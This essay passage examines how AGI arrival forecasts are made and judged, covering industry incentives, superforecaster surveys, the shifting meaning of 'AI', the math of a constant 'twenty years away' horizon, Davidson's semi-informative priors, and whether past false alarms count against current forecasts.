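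Funding gives people a more direct reason to name early dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. Large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Their forecasts help to justify the spending, and the spending makes the forecasts more believable, so it isn't independent support for early dates, even though the companies are risking their own money. A company may also invest without expecting AGI soon, because it fears that a competitor will get there first.

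Such beliefs can partly make themselves true. Gordon Moore, who first described the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

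In the spring of 2026, people with nothing to sell did not expect AI much later than others did, which suggests that self-interest is not the main cause of early dates. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a median date of 2047, assuming it comes before 2100, three years earlier than the experts' date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances by 2030, and opinions differed more within the groups than between them.

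Superforecasters read what companies and researchers say, so their agreement is not fully independent. It still suggests that incentives affect what chief executives announce more than what informed people believe. Incentives probably mattered more in the early 1980s, when researchers complained that competition for money was driving them to exaggerate.

### Whether the goal moved

Many people in the field believe that once a machine can do something, others stop calling it AI. Programs that read print, play chess or plan a route once counted as AI research and are now seen as ordinary software. If people reserve the name for whatever machines still can't do, AI will always seem to be in the future, however much progress there is.

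People often had a good reason for the change. The founders had expected chess to reveal how intelligence works in general, although many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016). When Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, people learned that chess had been a poor test of general ability, without necessarily changing their minds about what they wanted from AI.

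Fisher and Severini go further and argue that intelligence is an abstract idea that depends on the observer's beliefs. They note that computers have long been far better than people at heavy calculation, but that this has never settled whether computers are intelligent. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but many forecasts did not depend on that word.

The changing meaning of "AI" explains why progress got little credit, but it does not excuse the early forecasts, which mostly failed by their own standards. The forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 was wrong whether or not chess programs counted as AI. The main goal has also changed little. Simon's "any work that a man can do" is close to what recent surveys call high-level machine intelligence. If anything, the meaning of AGI has become looser lately. Jensen Huang, for example, announced its arrival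 without defining it.

### Is a constant "twenty years away" irrational?

It sounds foolish to say in 1960, 1980 and 2000 that AI is twenty years away, but it need not be. Suppose that AI has the same chance *p* of arriving each year. The median wait is twenty years if there is an even chance of twenty failures in a row:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 3.4%

If AI does not arrive this year, the chance next year is still 3.4%, and the median wait is still twenty years. In the same way, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty, however old it is.

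The drawback is that a long run of failures then becomes rather unlikely. The probability of 70 years without success, roughly the time from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 to 2026, is

(1 − 0.034)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. This is bad luck, but not so unlikely that it refutes the forecaster. Events with a probability of 9% happen all the time.

However, nobody in 1956 had good reason to be sure the chance was exactly 3.4% a year, and a forecaster who is unsure how hard the problem is should take each failure as a sign that it is harder than they thought. Consider someone who thought it equally likely that the right median was 20 years or 100 years. Seventy years of failure have a 9% probability if the median is 20 years and 62% if it is 100. By 2026 this person should give the 20-year median only about a 13% chance of being right, and their median wait should have grown from about 41 years to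 about 83.

That makes the constant horizon reasonable only for someone who was very confident from the start, or who saw enough progress along the way to make up for the failures. A whole field can also keep a constant horizon if new optimists replace older ones who drop out, even if no single person does.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) worked out this kind of reasoning for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and since then had learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. The report defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI explains that the model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

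The simplest way to estimate an unknown chance is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the proportion of successes. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, that is 1 success in 66, so the chance for the next year is 1/66. Each further failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction. The chance of no AGI for another 16 years is therefore

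65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 ≈ 0.8

which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied before any research had been done, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on the unit of time, as Henry Adams's date for the limit of thought did. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade to 99%.

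The remedy is to choose a more sensible chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure, assuming one imaginary success as in Laplace's rule. To choose *N*, Davidson looked at comparable undertakings. Eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had pursued successfully took a median of 75 years, but counting only successes makes such efforts look easier than they are. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. Inventions that transformed work were rare, so one on the scale of AGI should have less than a 1 in 130 chance each year. Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate.

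The table compares three forecasters who started in 1956 and had seen 70 years of failure by the end of 2026:

| Forecaster | Median wait at the start | Chance of 70 failures | Median further wait in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 3.4% a year | 20 years | 9% | 20 years |
| Laplace's rule | 1 year | 1.4% | 71 years |
| Davidson's 1/300 | 299 years | 81% | 369 years |

For both Laplace's forecaster and Davidson's, the expected wait grows by a year with every year that passes, but this matters much less for Davidson's, who expected a long wait all along. Seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concluded that failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the next few years. If someone thinks the chance is very low, it must be mostly because they believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

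Counting years also gives 1960, when a few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore tried counting growth in the total work of researchers or in the computing power used for AI. Both were rising fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials. The central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% using researchers' work and to 15% using computing power. Davidson combined these approaches, allowed a 10% chance that AGI was impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

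Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI has come from the model. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made the model's near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By 2026 it probably made them too low. One of Davidson's comparisons shows how much had changed. If conjectures are settled at a rate of 1 in 170 a year, about 0.3 of the 100 most-discussed open problems should be settled in six months, but 32 were settled in the six months before December 2026.

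### "They were wrong before"

Muehlhauser began his study of old forecasts because he kept meeting the view that people had repeatedly overhyped AI and were probably doing so again. A careful version of this argument starts in the 1950s, when researchers saw a program prove theorems and felt that human-level AI was near. Later researchers felt the same about other programs. If people get this feeling whether or not AI is near, it is no guide to when AI will come. Pointing out that today's programs are much better doesn't answer the argument, because the programs that impressed earlier optimists were also much better than what came before.

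Published predictions have consistently placed AI about the same number of years away, which gives this some support. AI Impacts notes that if the earlier methods were bad, that is some evidence against the later ones.

One reply is that only a few people made the early forecasts, and Michie's survey suggests that most of their colleagues expected a longer wait. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability", which suggests that enthusiasm for it was not general. Researchers also learned from their mistakes. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he was a first-year student in 1974. He recalled that when he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems "were looking more difficult". From then until the 1990s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near prospect, so the false alarms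 were not continuous. This reply weakens the argument but doesn't answer it, because some of the best-informed people in the field did make early forecasts.

The grounds for the forecasts have also changed. Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs that worked on small problems. Forecasters now have years of measurements of what AI systems can do, and can check their short-term predictions against them. The dates predicted in 1957 were too early, but recent errors, including those of 2025, have mostly been dates that were too late. Anyone who adjusts a forecast for past mistakes should therefore say which mistakes they mean, since the direction of the adjustment depends on them.

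In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes making the opposite mistake to Simon's. Matthews knew several people who decided early on to devote their careers to AI, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and thought it "a pretty bad bet". It turned out far better than Matthews expected. This is a useful warning against dismissing enthusiasts, but weak evidence about when AI will match humans. Matthews's examples are people who became successful, and they were right that AI would matter a great deal, which is much easier to predict than the date.

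Finally, past false alarms about AI do not show that it is far away. Suppose a smoke alarm is so faulty that it sounds on 90% of nights, whether or not there is a fire. Its owner should ignore it, but has no reason to think the house is safer than others. Likewise, if optimistic forecasts are worthless, people should set them aside and estimate the date from other evidence. The failures themselves are evidence for a longer wait, but Davidson's calculation shows that the effect can be small.

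### A dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini think that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about history. They describe two camps, "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They think the camps disagree on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognize it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

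The third question depends on whether new ideas appear faster than new obstacles. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that they do. Skeptics can cite a 2020 study by economists that found research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Kurzweil's longtime critic Theodore Modis holds that growth always levels off, but his forecasts from growth curves have also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they need favorable answers to all three questions.

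There is good evidence that the disagreement is only partly technical. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds.

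The argument is weaker when applied to dates for human-level AI. Someone who expects it within ten years need only believe that current progress will continue that long and will be enough. They don't need a law of history or endless exponential growth. They can also avoid arguing about the nature of intelligence by defining AGI by the work a machine can do. A skeptic who says that progress will stop before then must also defend a prediction.

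People's views also respond to technical news, though slowly. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology like credit cards, 8 is electricity and 9 is agriculture. Over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, although about three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point. Deep beliefs about history may explain why most people moved so little, but they cannot explain the rise in the averages.

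Some of the most important disagreements are technical. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central one is whether AGI will require a fundamentally new approach or just larger versions of existing systems. Researchers can test this, at least in part, by building the larger systems and seeing what they can do.
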